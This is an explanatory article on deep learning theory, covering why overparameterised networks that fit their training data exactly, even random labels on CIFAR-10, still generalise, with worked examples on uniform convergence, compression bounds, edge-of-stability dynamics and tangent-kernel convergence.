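# The interpolation regime: neural networks that reach 100% training accuracy and how they generalise

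## What it means to fit the training data exactly

A model interpolates its training data when it reproduces every training example exactly, including any mistakes. Statisticians long took this as a sign that the model would predict new data poorly. Neural networks often have far more parameters than training examples, and many fit their training data exactly or almost exactly yet still predict new data well. Explaining why has been a central problem in deep learning theory since about 2017.

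In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that pair an input with a label. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, consists of 60,000 small photographs, each labelled with one of ten classes such as cat, ship or truck. Researchers usually train on 50,000 and hold back 10,000 for testing. A model is a function from inputs to predictions, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In a neural network, most parameters are weights on the connections between units. A model is overparameterised if it has more parameters than it needs to fit the training set exactly.

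The training error is the share of training examples that the model gets wrong. The test error is the share of held-back examples that it gets wrong, and it estimates the error on new data. The generalisation gap is the error on new data minus the training error. Nearly all the theory assumes that training examples and new examples are drawn independently from the same distribution.

Labels can also contain variation that no model could predict from the input, because annotators make mistakes and measuring instruments fluctuate. This label noise sets a lower limit on the test error. In *Fit without fear*, Belkin (2021) considers a two-class data set in which a fraction q of the labels are replaced by coin tosses. Half the tosses match the original label, so about q/2 of the labels end up wrong, and no rule can have an error below q/2 on new examples with the same noise. An interpolating model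 has zero training error, so its generalisation gap is at least q/2, however much data it trains on.

### Accuracy is not loss

Training uses a loss, a smooth measure of how bad each prediction is, because it cannot work directly on the number of mistakes, which changes in jumps and doesn't show which way to adjust a weight. In regression, where the label is a number, the loss is usually the squared difference between prediction and label. In classification, it is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class.

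Fitting the training data exactly means zero loss in regression and 100% training accuracy in classification, which is a much weaker condition. If a model choosing between two classes gives the correct one a probability of 0.51, the example counts as correct, yet its cross-entropy is −ln 0.51, or about 0.67, barely below the 0.69 it would have if both classes were equally probable. With ten classes, a probability of 0.11 is enough for a correct answer if the other nine share the rest equally, and the loss is then about 2.2.

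Squared loss can reach zero, but cross-entropy cannot with finite weights. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities using exponentials, so every class has a probability above zero, and the correct class would reach 1 only if its score were infinitely far ahead. Training can still lower the loss by widening the lead. Multiplying the scores in the two-class example by 100 raises the probability of the correct class from 0.51 to 0.98 and lowers the loss to about 0.02 without changing any prediction. A network with 100% training accuracy can therefore keep changing for as long as training continues.

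### The classical expectation

Classical theory has two explanations for why fitting noise should do harm. The older one splits the expected squared error on new data into noise, bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the truth and the model's average prediction, averaged over all the training sets that chance might have produced. Variance is how much the predictions differ between those training sets. A straight line through curved data has high bias and low variance, while a polynomial that passes through every point has low bias and high variance. As models grow, bias falls and variance rises, so test error follows a U-shaped curve, and the practitioner tries to find its lowest point. This is the bias-variance trade-off. Belkin quotes the standard advice from a popular textbook, *The Elements of Statistical Learning* by Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman, that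 a model with zero training error "is overfit to the training data and ...".

The other explanation is uniform convergence. Think of training as the selection of one function from a class of candidates. If the class is limited enough, then with high probability every function in it has a training error close to its error on new data, all of them at once, and it does not matter which one training returns. With n training examples, the typical guarantee has the form

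error on new data − training error < a term of order √(capacity / n).

Capacity measures how flexible a class of functions is. The best-known measure, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way using two labels. For straight lines in the plane, it is three. Capacity need not match the number of parameters. For example, the family of curves sin(αx) has one parameter but infinite capacity (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*).

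Ignoring constants, a capacity of 500 with 50,000 training examples bounds the gap between training and test error at 0.1. A capacity of 50,000 gives a bound of 1, which is uninformative because error rates never exceed 100%. A class of models that can fit any labels on the n training inputs has a capacity of at least n, so the bound is equally uninformative for exactly the networks that interpolate most easily. These include large image classifiers, which can fit even random labels.

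Belkin argues that, because of noise, even a better measure of capacity could not fix the bound. If q is 0.8 in the coin-toss scheme, the best possible error is 0.4 and blind guessing gives 0.5, so a correct and useful bound for an interpolating model would have to fall between the two. It would have to be tight to within a factor of 1.25, and its capacity term would somehow have to reflect the noise level. Belkin knew of no general bound of this kind, and cites a proof by Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter that uniform bounds cannot account for good prediction in certain settings.

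A network can still generalise well when the bound is empty, because the guarantee covers the worst case over all possible sources of data. As Sterkenburg and colleagues stress, a very flexible class may do well on the sources that matter. The textbook's "typically" was based on statistical experience, not a theorem.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks the puzzle is overblown, because another family of bounds, decades old, handles interpolation perfectly well. Before seeing any data, give every candidate function a weight P, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

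error on new data ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The bound on test error depends on the weight P given to the one function that training returned, not on the size of the class. If short descriptions get large weights, a network that compresses to C bits has ln(1/P) of roughly 0.69C, so a very large network can have a good guarantee if it is compressible. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 test error of a network with millions of parameters, valid with at least 95% probability. Wilson also argues that bias and variance need not trade off. For example, a polynomial of order 150, with a penalty that grows with the order of each term, fits a smooth curve to simple data but can still fit pure noise.

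With 50,000 examples and no training error, this kind of guarantee can bound the error at 10% only if the network compresses to about 1,400 bits, less than 200 bytes. The bound applies to a network that has already been trained and doesn't explain why training should produce a compressible one. Sterkenburg and colleagues have a more basic worry about explanations that appeal to the simplicity of a single function, because the length of a description depends on the code, and no code has a special claim to be the right one.

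### Gradient descent and the stability limit

Almost all neural networks learn by some form of gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the gradient of the training loss (the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. The learning rate η, or step size, scales each move: new weights = old weights − η × gradient. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. As the learning rate approaches zero, the steps merge into a smooth path called the gradient flow.

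The curvature of the loss limits how large the learning rate η can be. For a single weight w, suppose the loss is ½λw², a parabola with its minimum at zero and curvature λ > 0. The gradient is λw, so one step turns w into w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w, and after t steps the weight is (1 − ηλ)^t times its starting value. It shrinks towards the minimum only if the factor 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which means λ < 2/η. When λ is between 1/η and 2/η, the factor is negative, and w jumps from one side of the minimum to the other while getting closer to it. When λ is above 2/η, each jump is longer than the last.

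With many weights, the same sum applies separately along each principal direction of curvature, meaning each eigenvector of the matrix of second derivatives. The largest eigenvalue, known as the sharpness, determines whether the steps are stable. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* with a bowl whose two curvatures are 20 and 1. At η = 0.09, the stability limit 2/η is 22.2, and each step multiplies the two coordinates by −0.8 and 0.91, so both shrink towards zero. At η = 0.11, the limit is 18.2. The steep coordinate grows in magnitude by a factor of 1.2 per step, about 38-fold in twenty steps, although the shallow one still converges. The basic form of momentum, a common variant that carries over a share β of the previous step, raises the limit to (2 + 2β)/η.

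Unlike a parabola, a network's loss has curvature that changes as the weights move. Cohen and colleagues found that under full-batch gradient descent with learning rate η, the sharpness (the loss's largest curvature in any direction) tends to rise until it reaches 2/η. In one run with η = 0.01, where this limit is 200, the weights then began to oscillate, as the parabola predicts, and the loss spiked after about 215 steps. Training did not diverge, however. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200 while the loss kept falling unevenly, a phase that Cohen and colleagues named the edge of stability. With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually drops again late in training because the loss is nearly flat around confident correct predictions. Under SGD, the sharpness does not settle at 2/η, though learning rate and batch size still influence it strongly.

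### Many exact fits

An overparameterised model can fit its training data exactly in many ways. For example, suppose a model with two weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, with input (1, 1) and label 2. Every pair of weights on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits this example exactly, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (10, −8). For the new input (1, 0), these three pairs predict 1, 2 and 10, so the training data alone doesn't determine the prediction.

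Each training example imposes one equation on the weights, and each equation normally removes one dimension from the set of solutions. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that for a network with p parameters, smooth units and n examples, each labelled with a single number, the zero-loss weights generically form a smooth surface of dimension p − n, if there are any. At a typical point on this surface, the loss curves upwards in n directions and is flat in the other p − n. Cooper also showed that a network with a single hidden layer at least n units wide always has an exact fit, provided no two inputs coincide. If the inputs are projected onto a line where they remain distinct, the units can be set to switch on one after another along it. Each output weight can then be chosen to fit one more point without changing the fit at earlier points. For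 classification with cross-entropy there is no zero-loss surface, but the weights with 100% training accuracy fill a whole region of weight space.

Gradient descent may not find an exact fit even when one exists. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, conjecture that surplus parameters make the search easy even though the loss is non-convex.

In the two-weight example, gradient descent ends at the exact fit nearest to its starting point. Every gradient points along the diagonal (1, 1), so training that starts from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), and training that starts from (3, 1) ends at (2, 0). *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) reports the same behaviour in a simplified neural network that learns to imitate another network. Theorists call a preference for some exact fits over others the implicit bias of the training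 method when no explicit penalty produces it.

The learning rate can also limit which exact fits gradient descent settles at. Suppose the prediction is a × b × x, the only training example has input and label 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Every pair with ab = 1 fits exactly, and its sharpness is a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 16 at (4, ¼). Gradient descent with learning rate η can settle only where the sharpness is below 2/η. With η = 0.5 the limit is 4, so it can settle at the first pair but not the second. With η = 0.1 the limit is 20, so it can settle at either. Both pairs compute the same function here, but in a larger network, exact fits of different sharpness generally make different predictions on new inputs.

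Researchers disagree about how much it matters which exact fit training finds. In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) studied linear classifiers with many more dimensions than examples and a signal of fixed strength. They proved that all but an exponentially small fraction of the exact fits have nearly the same error on new data. In simulations with 3,000 dimensions, gradient descent did clearly better than this typical fit, so fits as good as the one it finds are extremely rare. The advantage fades as the number of examples grows. Wilson holds that in large networks good fits vastly outnumber bad ones. He cites an experiment in which drawing random weights until the loss was low gave networks that were competitive with conventionally trained ones. Both findings can be right, because Chen and El Alaoui sample evenly from linear rules, whereas random weights in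 a deep network produce some functions more often than others, and the architecture may already make good fits much more likely.

### A state, not a requirement

Interpolation describes the state of a trained model and is not required for good prediction. Belkin points to models for which some explicit regularisation provably gives better predictions than an exact fit, and notes that practitioners rarely train neural networks to completion. They usually stop early, once the error on held-out data no longer improves, which saves computation and can keep some noise out of the model.

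"Overfitting" often implies bad predictions, so Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer "benign interpolation" for the harmless kind. Bartlett and colleagues use "overfitting" literally, to mean fitting the data more closely than the noise warrants, and most of the literature follows them. Overfitting is benign if the test error added by fitting noisy labels exactly vanishes as the data set grows, tempered if it stays bounded, and catastrophic if it becomes ruinous. The interpolation threshold is the model size, or amount of data, at which the model can only just fit all the training data. Test error often peaks near this threshold before falling again.

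Peter Bartlett, a statistician at Berkeley, divided the field into three problems in a May 2026 lecture, *Modern machine learning methods* (Bartlett, 2026). They are what optimisation gains from steps too large to approximate gradient flow, which solutions gradient methods favour, and when those solutions can overfit and still predict well. Interest in large steps is fairly recent. Theorists traditionally treated gradient descent as a stable differential equation solved in small time steps. In *Benefits of instability in gradient optimization methods*, Bartlett (2025) contrasts this view with the practical success of learning rates large enough to make the loss oscillate. Wu, Wang and Fazel (2025), in *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, go further and say that the best training runs in practice are constantly in the unstable regime. They credit large steps with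 faster optimisation and less overfitting.

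## Image classifiers trained on random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of the training photographs with random ones and trained standard image classifiers exactly as before. They reported that the networks fitted the random labels with little extra training. The result started a dispute over what a theory of generalisation should explain that was still going on in 2026.

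### The experiment

Zhang and colleagues prepared six versions of CIFAR-10, including the unchanged original for comparison. In the partially corrupted version, each label was replaced by a random class with a fixed probability p, and in the random-label version every label was random. The other three versions changed the images instead. "Shuffled pixels" rearranged the pixels of every image in the same random way, "random pixels" rearranged each image differently, and "Gaussian" replaced the photographs with noise of the same mean and variance. Each random label was drawn once and stayed with its image, so a network could memorise it over many passes through the data.

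Zhang and colleagues mainly used a small version of Inception, a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters. They also tried a small version of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, and fully connected networks, which have no built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. They trained all of them by SGD with momentum. The learning rate started at 0.1 for Inception and 0.01 for the rest, and shrank by 5% after each epoch, or pass through the training set. The learning rates over all epochs therefore add up to at most 20 times the first one, which limits how far training can move the weights. They kept the same schedule for the random labels.

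The table gives the results, in per cent, of training without data augmentation (altered copies of the training images) or weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

| Network | Parameters | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
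| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Inception's generalisation gap was about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones, although the architecture, images and learning rates were the same. Fitting the true labels exactly did not guarantee good predictions either. The network with three hidden layers has slightly more parameters than Inception and also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels, but it classified only about half of the test images correctly.

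With random labels, the loss took longer to start falling and then dropped quickly. Random pixels and Gaussian noise were faster to fit than random labels on real photographs, perhaps because noise images lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object. Training slowed as the share of corrupted labels rose, but even entirely random labels lengthened it only by a small constant factor. Test error rose steadily with the corruption, up to the 90% of blind guessing. In between, the networks memorised the wrong labels and still picked up the signal in the correct ones. (With a larger learning rate, a network may leave some noisy labels unfitted, as a later section describes.)

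ImageNet is much larger, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. The full-size Inception V3 reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without retuning, against 99.53% on the true ones. This is close to interpolation but falls short, since the network did not fit the random labels of about 61,000 images.

Explicit regularisation, meaning any technique added to limit overfitting, mostly did not prevent memorisation. With weight decay, Inception and the larger fully connected network still reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random labels, but AlexNet failed to converge. With data augmentation, Inception fitted more than 99% of the random labels, but only after longer training with a decay factor of 0.999 instead of 0.95. The paper calls this the weight decay factor, but 0.95 is its learning-rate factor, so the change was probably a slower decline in the learning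 rate.

On true labels, weight decay raised Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 85.75% to 86.03%, while random cropping alone raised it to 89.31%. Regularisation mattered more on ImageNet, where removing it all lowered test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation can help but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

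### A small network that fits any labels

They also proved that memorising takes surprisingly few parameters. For any n distinct inputs with d coordinates each, some two-layer network with 2n + d weights reproduces any n numerical labels. Its hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network computes

c(x) = w₁ max(a·x − b₁, 0) + … + wₙ max(a·x − bₙ, 0),

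where the vector a has d entries and the n biases b and n output weights w supply the other 2n.

The first step of the proof is to choose a direction a along which no two inputs coincide, and to number the inputs in order along it, so that their positions are x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ. The biases are set so that b₁ < x₁ ≤ b₂ < x₂ and so on. Unit j is then off for every example before the j-th and on for the j-th itself. The network's output on the first example therefore depends only on w₁, its output on the second depends on w₁ and w₂, and each later output adds one new weight, wⱼ, multiplied by xⱼ − bⱼ. Because xⱼ − bⱼ is positive, the equations that set each output equal to its label can always be solved in order, one weight at a time.

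For example, the inputs 1, 2 and 3 can be fitted to the labels 1, −1 and 1 using biases 0, 1 and 2. The first equation is w₁ = 1. The second, 2w₁ + w₂ = −1, gives w₂ = −3, and the third, 3w₁ + 2w₂ + w₃ = 1, gives w₃ = 4. The network's output is a zigzag line with slopes 1, −2 and 2, and each output weight is the change in slope at its bias. If the third label were −1, w₃ = 2 would fit it just as well.

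For the experiment's 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, 2n + d is 102,352, about a sixteenth of the number of parameters in the small Inception network. Like Cooper's construction, the theorem shows only that an exact fit exists, not that SGD would find this one or that it would be useful. The zigzag network predicts 15 for the input 10. With 50,000 inputs in an interval of length 1, the network would need a slope of about 100,000 to go from −1 to 1 between typical neighbours.

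### What the experiment rules out

Inception's two runs, one with true labels and one with random labels, used the same architecture, images, number of examples and training algorithm. The generalisation gap was 14 points with true labels and 90 with random labels. A bound that depends only on the factors the runs shared must allow for a gap of 90 points in both, so it cannot explain why the gap was much smaller with true labels.

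The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension has this defect, as the previous section explained. Rademacher complexity is even closer to the experiment. It measures how well the functions in a class can fit random labels of +1 and −1 on the training inputs, taking the best fit for each labelling and averaging over many labellings. A value of 0 means the fit is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Zhang and colleagues expect a value near 1 for networks like theirs, which would make the generalisation bound trivial.

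The uniform stability of a training algorithm is the largest change in loss, over all possible inputs and training sets, when one training example is swapped for another. If this value is small, the algorithm has a small generalisation gap on every data set, including a randomly labelled one. The value therefore cannot be small for SGD that runs long enough to fit random labels.

The experiment also rules out the reply that training reaches only a small, simple part of what the architecture can express. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, a simple class could not have fitted the random labels, so the training error would have been high.

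The random-label result does not contradict any theorem, and it leaves room for bounds that depend on the labels or on the function that training returns. Belkin noted that it does not rule out margin bounds, which give better guarantees to classifiers that score the correct label well above the others. The statistician Cosma Shalizi also finds no contradiction in his notebook *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024), and he gives boosting as an older precedent. Boosting combines many weak classifiers, and it often kept improving on new data after its fit to the training data had stopped changing.

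Shalizi uses a short calculation to show where the classical corrections for the optimism of training error fail. Suppose a regression model fits every label exactly, and someone measures the labels again at the same inputs, with fresh noise of variance σ². The model's predictions contain the old noise and the new labels contain the new noise, so the expected squared error is 2σ² for every exact fit. The classical corrections assume fixed inputs, so they give the same estimate for every exact fit. Good and bad exact fits differ only at inputs outside the training set.

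### The limits of uniform convergence

After 2016, many theorists tried to make uniform convergence explain generalisation by considering a smaller class of functions, replacing the parameter count with quantities such as the distance between the trained weights and their starting values. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested how such bounds change with the number of training examples, m. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a learning rate of 0.1 and one example per step. Test error fell roughly as m^−0.43, while the bounds grew as m^0.68. With ten times the data, error fell by a factor of 2.7 and the bounds rose by a factor of 4.8, because the weights moved further from their starting values on larger data sets. The bounds scaled better with m when the batches were larger.

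They then built an example in which every bound of the usual kind must fail. Each input has two parts. The signal part equals 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of squared length 1/m. The noise part consists of D independent Gaussian numbers, with D much larger than m, whose squares add up to about 32. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step per example with a learning rate of 1. Its final weights are 2mu on the signal part and, on the noise part, the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

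For a new input, the signal adds 4 to the score of the correct class. The noise adds almost nothing, because it is nearly perpendicular to the noise in the training inputs, so the classifier is almost always right. For a training input, the noise matches the noise the classifier has stored, which adds about 32 more. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input, while keeping the signal and the labels the same, changes the score to about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets every one of these inputs wrong.

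Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed data set is exactly as probable as the original. A two-sided uniform bound must cover the difference between a classifier's error on new data and its error on a data set, in either direction. The bound may exclude a small share of unlucky data sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. If it excludes at most a quarter, at least half of all data sets are still permitted together with their reversals. The bound must then cover a classifier with an error near 0 on new data and an error of 1 on a permitted data set, so it is near 1 and guarantees almost nothing. This is true even if the class contains only the classifiers that training returns, all of which predict well.

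Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to separate two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Its test error kept falling as the training set grew, but when they moved every training point to the other sphere and flipped its label to match, the network misclassified all of them. They conjecture that SGD finds functions that are simple on a large scale but have tiny distortions around the training points. These distortions would be too rare to affect test error, but would make the function too complex for a uniform convergence bound to explain why it generalises. They limit the claim to two-sided bounds and to training without explicit regularisation.

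### Bounds for a stand-in and for low-norm fits

Both defences of uniform convergence concentrate on linear regression with more parameters than data points. In *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019) accept that a direct bound fails. They prove that, for any class likely to contain the learned predictor, the uniform gap between training and test error keeps exceeding 1.5 times the noise variance, however much data there is. A bound that loose cannot show that the test error approaches the noise variance, as it does when overfitting is benign.

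*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020) compares the learned predictor with a surrogate, the predictor that the same method would return if the labels had no noise. The generalisation gap is then the sum of three terms: the surrogate's error on the noisy training labels, the extra error on new data from fitting the noise, and the surrogate's own gap. Uniform convergence bounds the surrogate's gap, and direct calculation gives the other two terms. This explains only part of the gap through uniform convergence, because the extra error from fitting the noise, the part that makes interpolation surprising, still needs its own argument.

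A more direct approach came from Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*. They ask for a guarantee only over predictors that fit the training data exactly, an old restriction that theorists had mainly used for data without noise. If the inputs are Gaussian with average squared length T, then with high probability every exact fit whose weight vector has length at most B satisfies

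error on new data ≤ (1 + a small term) × B²T/n.

They also show that the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly has length at most about ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/T), where w* is the true weight vector and σ² the noise variance, provided the inputs spread over enough directions. Substituting this for B gives the bound (σ + ‖w*‖√(T/n))². If T grows more slowly than n, the second term vanishes and the bound approaches σ², the lowest error any predictor can have, even though fitting the noise takes ever longer weight vectors.

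This result gives the nearly tight bound that Belkin asked for, at least for Gaussian inputs. It also avoids the problem posed by Nagarajan and Kolter's reversed data sets, because a classifier that mislabels a data set does not fit it exactly. Koehler and colleagues see no reason why the result should need Gaussian inputs, but their proof assumes them and covers only linear models.

### Whether simplicity explains it

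Wilson argues that the experiment does not call for a new theory. He points out that a Gaussian process, a statistical model that spreads probability over functions and favours smooth ones, gives the same results on CIFAR-10 with partly altered labels. It fits all the labels exactly, and its test error rises steadily with the share of altered labels. The probability that the model assigns to the training labels before fitting them falls as that share grows, so it can be used to distinguish real labels from random ones.

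*Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, a 2021 update by Zhang and colleagues, presents the random-label experiment as a framework "for interrogating purported measures of generalization". A measure that has the same value for true and random labels cannot explain why networks generalise better with true labels. The compression bound that Wilson favours passes this test. A random choice among ten classes for each of 50,000 images contains about 166,000 bits of information, and no code chosen beforehand can shorten most such lists. The bound includes the term √(ln(1/P)/2n), where P is the prior probability assigned to the trained network and n is the number of training images. For most random labellings, this term is at least about √(ln 10 / 2), or 1.07, which is more than any error rate. On real labels, a trained network may compress much further and get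 a useful bound.

The linear classifier in Nagarajan and Kolter's example stores noise that takes a long description. Deleting the noise gives a classifier with a short description and a good guarantee, but they prove that the guarantee does not carry over to the original.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to how the usual account uses the word "simple". It applies the word to the exact fits that training prefers and concludes that their simplicity is why they predict well. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that a theorem connects simplicity to a small generalisation gap for classes of functions, but they know of no comparable theorem for single functions. Compression bounds are tight only when the functions that fit the data are compressible, which is an assumption about the data. They discuss several ways to defend this assumption, without endorsing any: that the world is simple, that people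 collect and curate data in ways that leave simple patterns in it, or that each application needs its own justification.

The two sides disagree more about what counts as an explanation than about the mathematics. Wilson's bounds can certify that a particular network will generalise well. The random-label run shows that the same network's inductive biases don't help it generalise when the data doesn't suit them, so an explanation has to include some assumption about the data.

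*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) considers a large ReLU network of width W and depth D, with weights drawn uniformly at random from all the settings, within a fixed range, that fit the training data exactly. It proves that if a smaller network of width w and depth d can also explain the data, the randomly drawn network generalises, with an error that shrinks roughly as wdWD/n for n training examples. This is because a vast number of weight settings make the large network behave almost exactly like the small one, and they outnumber the bad fits. For a small network of width 10 and depth 3 inside a large one of width 1,000 and depth 10, wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about 10 million weights. The large network can also generalise well when some labels are corrupted. Because the result doesn't depend on a training algorithm, it supports Wilson's view that the architecture accounts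 for much of the generalisation.

### Sensitivity to the data

Uniform stability failed because it covers every data set, so some theorists now measure sensitivity on the data at hand. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (Katende, 2026) follows two training runs whose data sets differ in one example. At each step, the difference between their predictions is multiplied by a, and the differing example adds b. If a is 0.99 throughout, the difference never exceeds 100b. If a is 1.01, it can reach about 2 million b after 1,000 steps.

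The learning rate affects both a and b. For gradient descent on the parabola of the previous section, a is |1 − ηλ|, which exceeds 1 beyond the stability limit, and b is proportional to η. A small total guarantees a small gap, and in Katende's experiments the total's growth tracked differences in generalisation between optimisers and step sizes. Katende also argues that no such total can be small in some cases of benign overfitting in linear regression, where swapping one example changes some individual predictions a lot but hardly changes the average error.

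Benjamin Recht, one of the team behind the random-label experiment, has since gone further and removed probability from most of the argument. Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, object that nobody can verify the assumption that training and new data come from the same distribution. They compare two fixed data sets instead. For the minimum-norm exact fit in a linear model, they give an inequality with roots in the 1950s:

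error on the new data ≤ D² × (squared norm of the fit to both data sets − squared norm of the fit to the old data).

Here D measures how far the new inputs lie from the span of the old inputs. In the two-weight example of the previous section, the old data are the input (1, 1) with label 2, and the minimum-norm fit is (1, 1), with squared norm 2. Let the new input be (1, 0) with label y. The prediction is 1, so the squared error is (y − 1)². Fitting both examples requires the weights (y, 2 − y), which increases the squared norm by 2(y − 1)². The squared distance from (1, 0) to the line through the origin and (1, 1) is ½, so the right-hand side is also (y − 1)². The two sides are always equal when there is only one new example.

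For classifiers that separate the classes with the widest margin, Raginsky and Recht prove a similar result, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had already obtained in 1974. If each of the n examples is left out in turn and the classifier is refitted, the average loss on the omitted examples is at most R²‖f‖²/n, where R is the length of the longest input and ‖f‖ is the norm of the classifier fitted to all n. Unlike the VC dimension, this bound depends on the labels, through ‖f‖. If the inputs all have length R and are at right angles to one another, no example helps the classifier predict another's label. The squared norm is then n/R² for any labels, and the bound is exactly 1, the loss of a classifier that gives the omitted example a score of zero. If the examples do help predict one another's labels, the norm can stay small as n grows, and the bound then shrinks in proportion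 to 1/n.

These exact results apply to linear models and their kernel versions. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, Raginsky and Recht prove that, under local smoothness conditions, at least one minimiser of the training loss does well on the new data. They do not show that training finds it.

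## A very wide network trained by gradient descent to zero loss

Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, so on a non-convex loss it could stop at a point where the slope is zero but the loss is still positive. For very wide networks with squared loss, theorists have proved Bartlett and colleagues' conjecture that surplus parameters make an exact fit easy to find. The proofs also show which parts of the labels gradient descent fits first.

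### How the errors shrink

Let r be the list of errors on the n training examples, each a prediction minus its label, and let the loss L be ½‖r‖², half the sum of squared errors. The gradient of a prediction lists how fast the prediction changes as each weight changes. The tangent kernel K is the n × n matrix of inner products between these gradients. The entry of K for two examples is large if a weight change that raises the prediction for one also raises it for the other.

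A step of gradient descent moves the weights by −η times the sum of the examples' gradients, each multiplied by that example's error. If the network responds almost linearly to the step, the prediction for example i changes by −η times the sum of Kᵢⱼrⱼ over all examples j. For the whole list of errors, this is

r ← (I − ηK) r,

where I is the identity matrix. Each step multiplies the part of r along an eigenvector of K by 1 − ηλ, where λ is its eigenvalue. Every part shrinks to zero if the smallest eigenvalue is positive and η is below 2 divided by the largest. This is the stability limit again, because at an exact fit the non-zero curvatures of the loss equal the non-zero eigenvalues of K.

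For example, suppose the network treats two training examples almost identically, so that K has 5.05 on the diagonal and 4.95 off it. The eigenvalues of K are 10, for equal errors, and 0.1, for equal and opposite errors. With η = 0.1, equal errors vanish in one step, but opposite errors shrink by only 1% per step and take about 460 steps to fall a hundredfold. A larger learning rate doesn't help much, because training diverges above η = 0.2. Even at the best constant value, about 0.198, a hundredfold reduction takes about 230 steps.

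Suppose the predictions start at zero and both labels are 1. One step of gradient descent fits both examples. If an annotator has mislabelled the second example as −1, one step gives predictions of only 0.01 and −0.01, and the network needs hundreds more steps to fit the wrong label. The weights also have to move ten times as far, about 4.5 instead of 0.45.

Similar inputs usually have similar labels, so much of the signal lies along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Random label noise is spread across all n eigenvectors, and gradient descent fits the parts along eigenvectors with tiny eigenvalues last. Stopping early can therefore leave much of the noise unfitted. The same mechanism may explain why Zhang and colleagues' networks trained more slowly as the share of corrupted labels rose. However, eigenvectors with small eigenvalues can also contain signal, such as a subtle difference between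 two similar species of bird.

### Why non-convexity does not stop training

The calculation above treats K as fixed, but K depends on the weights, so a proof for networks needs a more general argument. The classical theory of convex losses does not apply, because the loss of an overparameterised network is generally non-convex even very close to an exact fit, as Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) explain in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*. The model a × b × x from the first section, with input and label 1, is an example. The weights (2, ½) and (½, 2) both fit exactly, but the point halfway between them predicts about 1.56. The loss therefore rises between two points where it is zero, which a convex loss cannot do. The same happens between any two exact fits on the same branch of the curve ab = 1, however close they are.

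Liu and colleagues use a different condition, called PL* after the mathematicians Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz. A loss satisfies it in a region of weight space if, for some μ > 0, every point there has

½‖∇L‖² ≥ μL.

The gradient can then vanish only where the loss is zero, so training cannot get stuck at a nonzero loss in this region. With squared loss, ‖∇L‖² equals rᵀKr, which is at least the smallest eigenvalue of K times ‖r‖², and ‖r‖² = 2L. PL* therefore holds with μ equal to the minimum of that eigenvalue over the region.

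The convergence rate follows in two steps. If the sharpness stays below 1/η, each step of gradient descent lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇L‖². By PL*, this is at least ημL, so

loss after t steps ≤ (1 − ημ)ᵗ × starting loss.

The steps also shrink geometrically, so the path has finite length. Liu and colleagues prove that if PL* holds in a ball around the starting weights, with radius proportional to 1/μ, the ball contains an exact fit and gradient descent converges to one, whatever the shape of the loss outside the ball. The proof requires sharpness below 1/η, so it does not cover training at the edge of stability, where sharpness is about 2/η.

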